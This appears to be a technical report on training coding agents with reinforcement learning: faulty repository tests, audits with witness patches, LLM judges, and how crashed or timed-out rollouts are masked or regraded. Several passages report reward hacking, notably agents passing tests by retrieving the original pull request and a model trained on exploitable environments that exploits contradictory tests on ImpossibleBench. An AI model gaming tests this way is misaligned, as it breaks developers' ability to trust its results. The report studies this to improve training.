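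Hidden demands fit the systematic model better, but they differ from the errors Egashira and colleagues studied. Their checker had the same quirk on every question, so the policy could adapt once and benefit on all of them. Repository tests, by contrast, may require a particular sentence in pandas and a private method in DVC, and no single habit satisfies both. The habits that could help across tasks are recalling the project's published code, guessing the most conventional choice, and doing more than the issue asks.

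### Faulty tasks in a real training run

Zhang and colleagues tracked such tasks through their three training runs on 512 original SWE-Gym tasks. Their audit had found 142 of the 512 faulty, meaning that a test rejects a reasonable fix and rewriting the task statement did not, or could not, solve the problem. In eight attempts at each, the base model had never solved 57 of the 142 and had sometimes solved the other 85.

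The never-solved faulty tasks had almost no influence on the policy. They made up 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% (21 of 2,365) of the groups that produced a gradient. Their average reward stayed at 0.8% during training, so the policy did not learn to guess what their tests required. More than two thirds of the groups in which every rollout failed came from faulty tasks, so roughly one rollout in seven used computing time on a faulty task without producing an update.

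The sometimes-solved faulty tasks supplied 461 gradient-carrying groups, or 19.5%. The share is 12.2% when counting only faults that both families of auditing models confirmed. A filter that drops never-solved tasks removes none of these groups.

A task with a faulty test can still produce a group in which every failed patch really is wrong, so the share of updates that went wrong may be lower than 19.5%. To check, Zhang and colleagues removed the faulty assertions and re-ran the tests on patches that had scored 0. They could do this completely for 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks. On those tasks, 30% of the rejected patches now passed, and 26 of the 49 gradient-carrying groups contained at least one such patch. If the same proportion held for all 85 tasks, about a tenth of the gradient-carrying groups would have contained a patch penalised only because of the faulty assertions. Some of those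 patches may still be wrong in ways the remaining tests miss.

In one example group, the task (pandas-53409) is to deprecate passing JSON text directly to a function that reads JSON, which means warning users that this will stop working. The issue doesn't specify the warning's wording, but the hidden test requires the pandas developers' exact wording, including a second sentence telling users to wrap the JSON text in a "StringIO" object.

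All eight rollouts in the group added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and passed. Four others failed only the test that checks this wording. With two of eight rollouts rewarded, the formula gives the same advantages as in the earlier example, +1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a failure. Zhang and colleagues used a variant, Dr. GRPO, that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the values would be +0.75 and −0.25. Either way, the update favoured reproducing the developers' wording over writing an equally good warning in other words.

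In another task, moto-5137, the issue is a request to split long results from one function into pages. The tests also require this for a second function that the issue doesn't mention. Of 40 rollouts, 30 failed only the test for the second function. Four of the five groups had no gradient. The fifth had one rewarded rollout, which was the only one of the 40 that changed the second function, so this task only trained the policy to make changes beyond those requested in the issue.

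### Do these tasks teach guessing or test exploitation?

The pandas and moto groups show only the direction of an update, which is weaker evidence than a lasting change in behaviour would be. Across six groups from pandas-53409, 8 of 48 rollouts (17%) earned the reward, compared with 2 of 8 attempts (25%) by the base model before training. These samples are small, but they show no sign that the policy was learning the sentence. Each run went through the task set only about two and a half times, so the policy had little opportunity to memorise one task's wording, and longer runs could turn out differently.

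There is much better evidence that policies learn to exploit tests when wrong or illegitimate solutions earn rewards. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team trained a model on software tasks without monitoring how it obtained its solutions. After training, an average of 28.6% of its attempts on three versions of SWE-bench passed the tests while using a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the original pull request. In a run that penalised these shortcuts, the figure was 0.6%. The share of attempts that passed without a shortcut was 40.2% in the unmonitored run and 60.5% in the monitored one.

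Hidden demands could add to this incentive. An agent that finds the original fix also finds the required names and messages, which an agent working only from the issue has to guess. During training, rollouts that retrieved the solution passed 72.3% of the time, against 60.0% for all rollouts. But the Qwen Team did not separate tasks with hidden demands from sound ones, so the difference may only reflect the advantage of having the answer.

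Not every false positive leads to exploitation. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), Rajan ran 873 rollouts from a set used to train a coding model by imitation. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the issue describes. Such patches can be ordinary mistakes that weak tests miss. Zhang and colleagues applied stricter tests to patches from their runs on audited tasks. Throughout training, these tests rejected about 19% of the previously accepted patches on the affected tasks, so the policy kept making these mistakes at about the same rate.

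Learned exploitation can also carry over to tasks with contradictory tests. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training gpt-oss-20b, an open model, on coding environments that reward exploits. The researchers then measured its behaviour on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task statement and an agent can pass only by exploiting them or writing code for the specific test cases. Prior training in following rules or values did not prevent the exploitation. But the training environments rewarded wrong solutions, whereas a hidden demand withholds reward from correct ones. To find out whether hidden demands alone have the same effect, researchers would need to train one model on tasks with hidden demands and another on repaired versions of the same tasks, then compare how often each exploits the tests on ImpossibleBench.

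## Telling a weak agent from a faulty task

A reward of 0 doesn't show whether the agent, the environment or the tests were at fault. A developer who wrongly blames the agent keeps a faulty task in training, while one who wrongly blames the task discards a hard problem that the policy could have learned from.

### An order for the checks

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the grader and the environment before blaming the agent. The checks in this table follow that order.

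| Check | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read how the rollout ended | A crash, or tests that never ran | Whether the agent caused a timeout or memory shortage |
| Run the reference fix and an empty patch in the same image | A broken image, or tests that accept the original code | Whether the tests accept other correct fixes |
| Run the agent's patch again | An unstable test or a temporary failure | Any fault that recurs every time |
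| Sample more rollouts, or try a stronger model | That some patch can earn the reward | Whether the failures come from difficulty or from unfair tests |
| Inspect the failing assertion | A requirement the agent could not have known | Whether the inspector's idea of a fair requirement is right |

A rollout's final status can help distinguish a weak agent from a faulty task. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, analyses 746 failed attempts. In 141 of them, the environment or the surrounding program broke down before the agent took a step, and another 79 left too little evidence to assign a cause. Nearly 30% of the failures therefore could not be used to judge the agent. The status also shows whether the tests graded the patch. In the training recipe of Liu and colleagues, a rollout that exceeds its limit on turns, tokens or time ends with a reward of 0.

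The reference fix should earn a reward of 1 and the empty patch 0 when run in the same image that graded the failed rollout. Even well-known benchmarks contain tasks that fail this check. When Zhang and colleagues prepared their evaluation, an empty patch passed two of 400 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the reference fix failed four of 642 tasks from the revised SWE-bench Pro.

A reference fix can fail on a sound task if the checking program misreads the test results. Liu and colleagues set aside 69 failing cases as measurement failures because this may have happened. The reference fix can also pass when the task is faulty, as it did with the Go dependency cache.

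The next check is to grade the agent's patch several times in fresh containers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes the general method, differential testing, which keeps the patch fixed, changes one condition, and checks whether the patch still fails. Reruns can reveal a doubtful rejection. Ding and colleagues found officially rejected patches that passed every time they ran them. But another rejected patch in their study passed only one of nine runs under identical conditions, so two or three reruns would probably have shown only failures.

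If the patch keeps failing, the developer should try another machine, since the result can depend on the machine, as it did with the Django patches. But a rerun can't undo a fault that disrupted the agent's attempt. An agent that received empty output for 40 steps, as in the KAT-Coder training run, may have submitted a patch that really is wrong. The reward of 0 is then correct, but it is weak evidence of the agent's ability.

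In the birthday library from the first section, running the reference fix exposes the missing time-zone data and, if the developer runs it after 29 February 2024, the leap-day test. Once someone has repaired both, the reference fix passes. The agent's patch still fails on every machine because its error message is worded differently, and someone has to read the test to discover this.

A useful first step is to check which kind of test failed. A failed pass-to-pass test usually means that the agent broke something. Badertdinov and colleagues found that some models fixed the reported issue but broke unrelated code, and they regard such failures as a useful signal. Zhang and colleagues examined cases where a patch passed every fail-to-pass test but failed pass-to-pass tests. They found only three tasks in which those pass-to-pass tests wrongly required the old behaviour.

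In *RoadmapBench* (2026), a benchmark of software version upgrades, experts assign a failure to the task if the instruction has a gap, a test is too strict, the image lacks a dependency, or the grading program is wrong. They assign it to the model if the design doesn't match the specification, the code has a bug, or the agent found an error but could not correct it within its turn limit.

### Why more samples do not decide

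Sampling more rollouts needs no judgement about the tests, which makes it an attractive shortcut. Suppose an agent writes a correct patch for a task 10% of the time. If the task is sound, each rollout has a 10% chance of a reward. If the task is flawed and its tests also reject nine in ten correct patches, the chance is only 1%. Suppose too that the two kinds of task are equally likely at the outset. After $n$ failures in a row, Bayes' rule gives

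$$P(\text{flawed} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{0.99^n}{0.99^n + 0.9^n}$$

For eight failures, this is 0.923 / (0.923 + 0.430), or about 68%. For 64 failures, it is 0.526 / (0.526 + 0.001), or 99.8%.

The calculation that 64 samples are enough to tell a flawed task from a sound one assumes that the agent would solve the sound version 10% of the time, a rate nobody knows in advance. A sound task that is simply harder, with a solve rate of 1%, produces the same rewards as the flawed one. Each further failure is then equally likely under both explanations, so the probability of a flaw stays at 50% however many samples the developer takes.

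The table also includes a mixed case in which half the tasks are flawed, a quarter are sound with a 10% solve rate, and a quarter are sound with a 1% solve rate.

| Failures in a row | Sound tasks solved 10% of the time | Sound tasks solved 1% of the time | Mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 68% | 50% | 58% |
| 64 | 99.8% | 50% | 67% |

In the mixed case, the probability that the task is flawed cannot exceed two thirds, because the samples rule out only the easier sound tasks. A reward doesn't show that a task is sound either. The flawed task in this example has a 47% chance of producing at least one reward in 64 attempts, because a correct patch can happen to match what the tests require.

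Real solve rates cluster near 0% or 100%. Liu and colleagues found that, early in a training run on R2E-Gym, 51.6% of rollouts were in groups whose eight rewards were all equal. That was 36 times the share expected if every rollout had the same chance of success. So a task with eight failures may have a solve rate far below 10%, where extra samples help least.

Zhang and colleagues took tasks that their 9-billion-parameter model had failed eight times and drew 16 more samples per task with a larger budget. Their audit classed 79.2% of the tasks that remained unsolved as flawed, compared with 34.4% of those that the model now solved at least once. The extra samples helped distinguish flawed tasks from sound ones, but a rule that discarded the unsolved tasks and kept the rest would have discarded many sound tasks and kept many flawed ones.

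A stronger model's failures can also come from faulty tests. In *Longtail-SWE*, Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 three attempts at each of 63 tasks in less common programming languages, and it solved 23. When they graded the same patches with corrected tests, at least 26 of the other 40 tasks had a passing patch. A strong model's success can also mislead, because the model may remember the published fix, as GPT-5.2 did with Django's `edit_only` parameter.

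Even when many agents all fail a task, it can be unclear whether the task is faulty or just hard. Wang and colleagues examined the 34 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that none of 131 leaderboard agents had solved. They found a mismatch between the issue and the pull request in 14 of them (41.2%), compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. The other 20 may be hard, or may have faults that the study's categories don't cover.

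### Auditing the tests with witness patches

Zhang and colleagues therefore judged the tests directly. They began with 2,265 usable tasks from SWE-Gym and ran each task's tests without network access, using both the reference fix and an empty patch. They removed tasks whose reference fix failed, whose tests needed the network, or whose fail-to-pass tests were flaky. They also screened out misleading task statements and pull requests that human annotators had labelled defective. This left 2,001 tasks whose assertions they could judge.

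Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, and GPT-6.1 Sol, running in Codex, each rated every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. Both received the task statement, the test code, relevant code from the repository, and the reference fix, marked as only one possible solution. They also had access to the later discussion of the issue, marked as hidden from the agent. They were not given how often any model had solved the task. That information might have led them to look harder for faults in tasks that no model had solved, which would make a later comparison of faults with difficulty circular.

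Each family scored the task 0 if no assertion could reject a correct patch, and 1 if it was unsure. A score of 2 or more meant that it could name a reasonable alternative fix and the assertion that would reject it. The scores determined what happened next:

- If both families gave a 0, the task was cleared without further tests.
- If both gave at least 2, each family's coding agent wrote a witness patch and ran the tests on it. Each family judged only its own witness.
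- In almost all other cases, the families wrote and ran witnesses, reviewed each other's, and debated once.

A task was judged faulty only if a disputed assertion rejected a witness whose author considered it a reasonable reading of the statement. The debates cleared 171 of the 374 tasks they covered. For 128 of the 1,091 tasks judged faulty, only one family upheld the verdict.

In the pandas task about a deprecation warning, both families wrote witnesses that word the warning differently from the developers, and both witnesses fail at the line that checks for the developers' exact text. In 810 tasks, the two families' witnesses failed at least one of the same tests, even though neither family had reviewed the other's patch.

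Of the witnesses, 98.3% passed every pass-to-pass test, and 92.1% also passed every fail-to-pass test that contained no disputed assertion. The tests were therefore usually rejecting only the disputed detail. This matters because a witness that was simply a bad patch would prove little. The audit cost at least $1.30 per task, not counting the runs of the GPT coding agent.

### How far the verdicts can be trusted

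Several checks on this audit use Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two judges agree beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The two model families flag the same tasks | Kappa 0.80 |
| Two people judge whether an assertion's requirement is specified | Kappa 0.89 |
| Both people find a flagged requirement unspecified, never-solved tasks | 8 of 8 |
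| Both people find a flagged requirement unspecified, sometimes-solved tasks | 25 of 37 |
| Cleared tasks, chosen at random, that get a fault verdict after witnesses and debate | 2 of 79 |

The audit seems to err towards calling sound tests unfair. The two human reviewers, working separately and without AI help, both confirmed only about three quarters of the assertions it flagged, while a second check of the tasks it cleared found few missed faults.

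Wang and colleagues provide an outside comparison, in which two annotators labelled all 2,438 SWE-Gym tasks by reading the project records (inter-annotator kappa 0.91). The audit gave a fault verdict to 82% of the 726 tasks the annotators had marked as demanding more than the issue states, and to 37% of the 1,149 they had not. The two methods agree on about 70% of tasks. Some disagreement is expected because the annotators used narrower categories. The association is weaker on sometimes-solved tasks, where the audit gave fault verdicts to 46% of the marked tasks and 25% of the others.

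### Never-solved tasks are mostly faulty

The audit's main result is that tasks the base model never solved were much more likely to be flawed. Among the 512 original tasks that Zhang and colleagues used for training, the audit found flaws in 57 (74%) of the 77 that the model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 85 (20%) of the 435 that it solved at least once. The difference holds under stricter and looser definitions.

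| What counts as flawed | Never solved | Sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Fault verdict, and no successful repair | 74% | 20% |
| The same, plus tasks that were later repaired | 83% | 28% |
| Only verdicts that both families upheld | 68% | 13% |
| Main definition, tasks with one fail-to-pass test | 62% | 12% |
| Main definition, tasks with four or more | 83% | 32% |
| Human labels from Wang and colleagues, wider pool | 61% | 21% |

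A task with more tests gives the agent more ways to fail and is more likely to contain an unfair assertion. The number of tests could therefore explain the pattern without any direct link between faults and failure, but the gap remains among tasks with a similar number of tests.

The audit's verdicts also predicted which never-solved tasks a model could later learn to solve, even though the judges had not seen any solve rates. In later training, 7.6% of rollouts earned a reward on the never-solved tasks the audit had kept, compared with 0.8% on those it had found flawed.

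Flagging every task with eight failures in eight attempts would be correct about three quarters of the time in this sample, but would identify only 57 of the 142 flawed tasks (40%). The 40% depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The researchers limited never-solved tasks to 15% of the sample, but such tasks made up 54% of the pool they drew from, where the same rule would have identified about 82% of the flawed tasks.

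*The Verification Horizon* likewise reports that low-quality tasks are much more common among SWE-rebench tasks that an internal Qwen model never solved than among those it solved often. All these results depend on which model made the attempts. A stronger model would solve more of the hard but sound tasks, so a larger share of the tasks it still failed would probably be faulty.

A faulty task and a weak agent can also occur together. When Zhang and colleagues re-ran failed patches without the disputed assertions, about 70% still failed the remaining tests. Most of the failures on tasks with an unfair test therefore had another cause as well.

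### Cheaper judges

Writing and running witnesses for every suspicious task takes time, so many developers ask a language model for a verdict on the whole task. Precision and recall measure how well the model judges. Precision is the share of its positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of actual positives it finds.

| Judge | Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Verification Horizon* | Is the statement clear? | 100% | 83% |
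| *The Verification Horizon* | Do the tests match the statement? | 76% | 87% |
| Badertdinov and colleagues, average of three models | Is the issue underspecified? | 73% | 31% |
| Badertdinov and colleagues, all three models agree | Is the issue underspecified? | 88% | 6% |
| Wang and colleagues, best model on SWE-Gym | Do the issue and pull request differ? | 91% | 91% |
| Dobrovolskii and colleagues, three models in turn | Does the task have any defect? | 88% | 96% |

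The Qwen Team's judge is an agent that can read the repository and run commands in the task's container. It rates the clarity of the task statement from 0 to 3 and classifies the tests as consistent with the statement, stricter than it, or more lenient. The final verdict is a majority vote of several runs.

The judge is good at recognising unclear statements, such as one that points to a private Slack channel. Judging whether the tests match the statement is harder because the judge must work out what the tests cover. Showing it the reference fix as well as some examples raised recall on this question from 79% to 87%, although precision fell from 79% to 76%. If a positive verdict means that the tests match, as the label's name suggests, about a quarter of the tasks the judge approves have mismatched tests.

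Badertdinov and colleagues compared their judges with human labels for 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, counting an issue as underspecified if at least one of three annotators did. The published figures appear to measure how well the judges find such issues. If so, requiring all three models to flag an issue misses 94% of the underspecified ones. The pipeline probably catches more, because it removes a task if any of the three models finds the issue inadequate. But a clear issue can still come with an unfair test, which a filter for clarity isn't designed to find.

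Wang and colleagues' detector uses five agents. Three read different parts of the project records, a fourth combines their findings, and a fifth checks the result against the code. The detector reached 92% accuracy on SWE-Gym with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Qwen 3.5 Plus, accuracy was 81% and recall fell to 63%, so performance depends on the model as well as the procedure.

The judges in *Longtail-SWE* had high precision largely because most of the tasks in the sample, 51 of 65, were defective. The judges rejected 49 of the defective tasks, but also 7 of the 14 acceptable ones. At the same error rates, if only 30% of tasks were defective, more than half of the rejections would be mistakes.

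A single rating without a witness might be enough for some purposes. In the SWE-Gym audit, Claude's first rating matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks and GPT's on 95%. These figures overstate the accuracy of a single rating, because the final verdicts were partly based on those ratings. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a single rating is good enough to select training data.

### Who decides what is a reasonable reading?

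Running a witness patch shows that a test rejects it, but not that the patch should have passed. A patch that implements a strange reading of the issue can also fail. Calling the test faulty therefore depends on judging the witness reasonable, and in most of the SWE-Gym audit the model that made this judgement had also written the witness.

Using two model families reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because both learned from much of the same public text and may share the same idea of what an issue requires. The debates cleared 46% of the tasks that reached them, which shows how much a second opinion can matter. Those were the disputed cases, so the rate is probably much lower among the 878 verdicts that both families reached without a debate, but nobody has measured it.

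Instructing a judge only to find unfair tests can also bias it toward finding them. Liu and colleagues try to counter this by having their judge write, for each task, correct patches that differ from the reference fix and plausible patches that are wrong. The same program that computes rewards in training then grades both kinds. However, a single model writes the patches and interprets the results, and the published records are the model's own account of what it ran.

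Replacing the model with a person doesn't automatically solve the problem. Two engineers who examined the 65 tasks in *Longtail-SWE* agreed on only 40, with a kappa of 0.15. They later rejected 21 of the 25 disputed tasks, typically because one engineer had found a defect that the other had missed. The people who checked the SWE-Gym audit agreed far better when they looked at one marked assertion at a time. This suggests that people differ more in which faults they notice than in how they judge a fault once it is pointed out. Models could therefore search for faults and mark suspect assertions for people to judge.

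Patches from ordinary rollouts provide evidence that doesn't depend on what a judge can imagine. In six groups from the pandas task, 15 patches failed only the test for the warning's wording, and 11 passed once Zhang and colleagues removed the check on the message. The agents wrote these patches to solve the task, not to expose a fault in the test, so they are better evidence of a natural reading than a witness written to fail. This method works only if some rollouts get everything else right, so it is least useful on the tasks the agent finds hardest.

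## Discarding, repeating and correcting faulty rollouts during training

A training run produces rollouts faster than anyone can investigate them, so the training software must use a rule to handle rewards that may be wrong. The simplest rule is to exclude the suspect rollout from the update.

### Zero reward and zero weight

The algorithm treats a reward of 0 as a failure by the agent, and the update usually makes everything in the rollout less likely. Masking instead gives the rollout zero weight, so the update neither encourages nor discourages what the agent did.

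For example, in a group of eight rollouts, four patches pass, three fail, and one container crashes before the tests run. The table shows the advantages under three ways of handling the crash.

| Treatment of the crash | Average reward | Each pass | Each failure | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score it 0 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Score it 0, compute the advantages, then mask it | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
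| Leave it out before computing the average | 0.57 | +0.87 | −1.15 | 0 |

The first treatment punishes the agent for the crash. The second removes that punishment, but the crash still lowers the average, so both passing and failing patches look better than they should. The third compares the seven valid rollouts only with each other.

The error is worse when the other seven patches all pass. Scoring the crash as 0 gives it an advantage of −2.65 and gives each pass +0.38. Masking the crash after computing the advantages leaves the +0.38 in place, so the update reinforces seven rollouts that did equally well. Excluding the crash before computing them makes all seven rewards equal, and the group correctly has no gradient. If the other seven patches all fail, the advantages are 0 under every treatment. Whether the crash is removed before or after the advantages are computed therefore matters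 more as the policy improves.

### Which endings count against the agent

Before masking a rollout, the software has to decide whether the agent was to blame for how it ended. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, base this decision on the recorded stop reason. If $r$ is 1 when the patch passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the agent submitted its patch} \\ 0.5\,r & \text{if it reached a time, turn or token limit} \\ 0 & \text{if the container failed} \end{cases}$$

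A separate mask removes container failures and server errors from the update. The paper's text also excludes container failures from the reward calculation, but the formula gives them a reward of 0, which could enter the group average. Song and colleagues compare each reward with the average of the other three in a group of four. If three patches pass and one container fails, counting the 0 gives each passing patch an advantage of 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33, while leaving it out gives each an advantage of 0. Anyone reusing the formula would need to check which version the code computes.

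Du and colleagues mask rollouts that end in setup failures or wall-clock timeouts with a validity weight of 0 and exclude them from the advantage calculation. A rollout that reaches its turn or token limit keeps its test result.

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains two agents, one that writes a test from the issue and one that repairs the code using that test's output. If the repair agent's final test run breaks down, the paper's method sets that rollout's advantage to 0 after the group calculation, because a missing result doesn't show that the patch is wrong. However, as in the second row of the table above, a provisional reward for the broken rollout could still shift the other rollouts' advantages.

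For the test-writing agent, they also remove the faulty rollout from the group statistics. This rule is cleaner but can discard many rollouts, because they run each generated test on up to eight sample patches and drop the whole rollout if any run breaks down. If each run independently had a 1% chance of breaking down, the rule would discard 7.7% of the rollouts that use eight patches.

| Training system | Endings charged to the agent | Endings excused |
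|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Time, turn and token limits: half reward if the patch passes | Container failures and server errors |
| Du and colleagues | Turn and token limits: ordinary test result | Setup failures and wall-clock timeouts |
| Tao and colleagues, repair agent | Missing patch or forbidden test edit: 0. Revision rounds used up: latest patch graded | Final test run that breaks down |
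| Liu and colleagues | No valid submission, malformed tool call or exhausted budget: 0, later −1 | Rollouts that are too old for the current policy |

### Timeouts and exhausted budgets

The systems differ most in how they treat agents that run out of time or turns, because such an agent may have fixed the bug but not stopped in time. Early in Song and colleagues' training run, about 20% of rollouts reached a turn or token limit, often while the agent was still writing and revising its own tests. They all scored 0, the average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. When the team graded the code these rollouts had left, 24.3% of them, or about 5% of all rollouts, had resolved the issue.

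The team now submits the current code automatically when the agent reaches a limit, and gives half the usual reward if the code passes. Whether this encourages the agent's behavior depends on the other rollouts in the group, because a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the others. Suppose one rollout submits a correct patch, one solves the issue without submitting, and two fail. The rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the unsubmitted solution gets an advantage of 0.5 − 1/3, or +0.17. With a reward of 0 it would have got −0.33, the same as the failures. If the other three rollouts all submit correct patches, the unsubmitted solution gets 0.5 − 1, or −0.5. The rule therefore encourages the agent to solve the issue while solutions are rare, and discourages endless checking once they are common.

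Song and colleagues also address the cause by telling the agent after every turn how many turns it has left.

Liu and colleagues give no reward unless the agent submits with the exact command. They also end an attempt at the first malformed tool call, because the program around the model often returns an explanation of the error and lets the model continue. If the attempt then succeeds, the update reinforces the malformed call along with the useful work.

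They tested this on 160 tasks that their 4-billion-parameter model could sometimes solve, training on the same tasks many times. Training with a public recipe that lacked the strict rule collapsed by the 11th pass through the tasks. With the rule, success rose to 74.5% before training began to collapse at the 42nd pass. The collapse disappeared when they also checked the raw text of every tool call. After further fixes to the training system, success reached 95.8%.

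These results support strict checks on format, but they are weaker evidence about unsubmitted solutions, because the rule introduced several changes together. The final scores also don't measure how often the agent submits, since the evaluation grades the code whether or not the agent submits it.

In their later runs, Liu and colleagues lowered the reward for an invalid rollout from 0 to −1, which has a side effect on faulty tasks. If a task's tests reject seven properly submitted patches and the eighth rollout runs out of turns, the average reward is −0.125. This recipe subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation, so each rejected patch gets an advantage of +0.125 and the unfinished rollout gets −0.875. Under the earlier reward, this group would have produced no gradient. Now it trains the agent to submit something in time, even though the rewards don't distinguish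 correct patches from incorrect ones.

The better choice probably depends on how often the agent runs out of budget. A rule that ignores unsubmitted work loses a lot of information when a fifth of rollouts end that way, but very little when almost none do. In mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report that masking truncated answers helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long, possibly because a short limit cuts off good answers, while a long one mostly cuts off answers that were unlikely to succeed.

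Either way, developers should track the submission rate separately from the reward. In another public recipe that Liu and colleagues tried, the reward fell to 36.2% at one update as the submission rate dropped from 96% to 61%. It recovered within two updates. Someone looking only at the reward could have concluded that the model had suddenly become worse at fixing bugs.

A busy machine can push a good rollout past a wall-clock limit, but it doesn't change how many turns the rollout takes. This supports the distinction that Du and colleagues make. Under the half-reward rule, a slow machine could halve the reward for a correct patch.

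### When the agent causes the crash

Masking is safe only if crashes have little to do with what the agent does. Let $c$ be the probability that a way of working leads to a crash, and $s$ the probability that it succeeds if there is no crash. Scoring crashes as 0 gives an average reward of

$$(1-c)\,s$$

while masking gives an average of $s$ over the rollouts that remain. If $c$ is the same for every way of working, both averages rank them in the same order. If $c$ differs, masking can reverse the order.

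Suppose an agent can check its patch in two ways. If it runs only the relevant tests, it never crashes and solves 50% of its tasks. If it runs the whole test suite in parallel, it runs out of memory in 40% of rollouts and solves the task in 60% of the rest. The second method therefore has a success rate of only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Masking the crashed rollouts makes that rate appear to be 60%, so training would favour the worse method. Repeating a crashed rollout until one finishes has the same bias, because only the finished rollouts count.

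Du and colleagues found that rollouts in the same containers ended differently with different agent programs. Timeouts were the main cause of masked rollouts with Claude Code, and setup failures were the main cause with OpenCode. The infrastructure alone therefore can't explain the masked rollouts.

The average rollout with OpenHands also grew from 47 to 83 turns during training, which leaves more opportunities for a timeout. On the validation tasks, the share of attempts that used up their budget by repeating themselves rose from 1.6% to 5.4%. This doesn't show that masking encouraged longer rollouts, since the agents also began to check their work more often.

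Discarding old rollouts can introduce a similar bias. Liu and colleagues drop a rollout if the policy has changed more than four times since the rollout began. A group has to wait for its slowest member, so a long rollout is more likely to keep its whole group out of the update. Six copies of the model generate the rollouts. Sending each group to the least busy copy and capping each copy's load reduced the number of groups lost this way from 27 to 0.8 per update.

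Developers can check for this bias in several ways:

- Plot the share of masked rollouts over time and for each task. A steady rise on unchanged machines suggests that the policy is contributing to the crashes.
- Replay the recorded commands of a masked rollout in a fresh container on another machine. If 7.1% of containers fail at random, two failures in a row should happen only about 0.5% of the time. A second failure is therefore a good reason to suspect the commands or the task image.
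- Run the reference fix in the same image. If that also crashes, the agent probably isn't to blame.
- Report success both over all rollouts and over the completed ones. A widening gap between the two shows that masking is hiding more failures.

A reasonable rule would mask the first crash but score it 0 if a replay shows that the agent's commands exhausted a memory limit that the reference fix stays within. This would still penalize the agent for reckless commands, but not for a broken machine.

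Scoring real infrastructure failures as failed tasks can distort an evaluation. Du and colleagues compared four training sets, starting each run from the same model, and at first scored every rollout lost to a failure of the agent program as 0. The four scores for that starting model differed by up to 2.4 percentage points. When they counted only the tasks that had run, the difference fell to 0.8 points. Across the experiment, this correction changed the scores by 0.6 to 5.2 points, which is large enough to affect conclusions about the training data.

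### Running the grader again

If a crash or an unstable test affects only the grading, the software can grade the agent's saved patch again in a fresh container, which takes much less time than repeating the rollout. Du and colleagues measured an average of 920 seconds for a complete rollout and 36 seconds for its grading. Li and colleagues, whose own method replays parts of rollouts, report that tests took 9.4 seconds of a 100-second batch in ordinary training. Grading every patch twice would therefore add roughly 4% to 9% to these times.

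The rule for combining the results matters as much as the number of runs. The table assumes that each grading has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, whether or not the patch is correct.

| Rule | Correct patch rejected | Wrong patch accepted | Eight correct patches, at least one rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade once | 5% | 5% | 34% |
| Grade a rejected patch again and accept it if it passes | 0.25% | 9.75% | 2% |
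| Grade three times and take the majority | 0.7% | 0.7% | 6% |

Repeating only failed test runs takes little compute and removes most false negatives, but it gives wrong patches another chance to pass by luck. This is acceptable if the instability can only make tests fail, as with a lost network connection. If it can also make tests pass wrongly, a majority vote over several runs is safer.

Averaging the results of repeated gradings may not reduce the penalty for a faulty one if the advantage is divided by the standard deviation, as in the original GRPO formula. Suppose all eight patches in a group are correct, and that after three gradings each, one averages 2/3 and the other seven average 1. The standard deviation shrinks along with the difference between the rewards, so the first patch gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if its reward were 0. Without the division, averaging would change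 its advantage from −0.88 to −0.29. A majority vote is therefore the better choice for developers who divide by the standard deviation.

Li and colleagues averaged the results of two alternative continuations instead of using one. Unlike regrading, this requires the agent to write a new patch each time. In a single small run, the score rose by 0.4 points with twice as many replays. They note that averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct a systematic bias, which is also true of regrading.

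### Correcting the update for known error rates

A developer who knows how often the tests are wrong could leave the individual rewards alone and correct their average effect. Let $\rho^-$ be the share of correct solutions that the tests reject and $\rho^+$ the share of wrong solutions that they accept. Youden's index from the earlier section is then $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. Backward correction replaces each observed reward $r$ with

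$$\hat r = \frac{r - \rho^+}{J}$$

If the tests reject 40% of correct patches and accept 10% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.5, and the corrected reward is 1.8 for a pass and −0.2 for a failure. A correct patch then receives 0.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.1 × 1.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0, the same averages as with perfect tests.

Any single reward can still be wrong, and dividing by a small $J$ magnifies the noise. The correction also has to come after the group calculation. If it came before, the calculation would cancel it, because rewards of 1.8 and −0.2 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

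Forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho^-$. It gives each pass a weight of $\rho^-$ and each failure a weight of $\rho^- - 1$, which are +0.4 and −0.6 in the same example. A correct patch has an average weight of 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, while a wrong one has 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.5, which is $-J$. On average, correct patches contribute nothing to the update, and wrong ones become less likely.

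Cai and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, tested both corrections on mathematics. They estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small language model. When the checker rejected answers because of their format, forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With the errors that real checkers make, the corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

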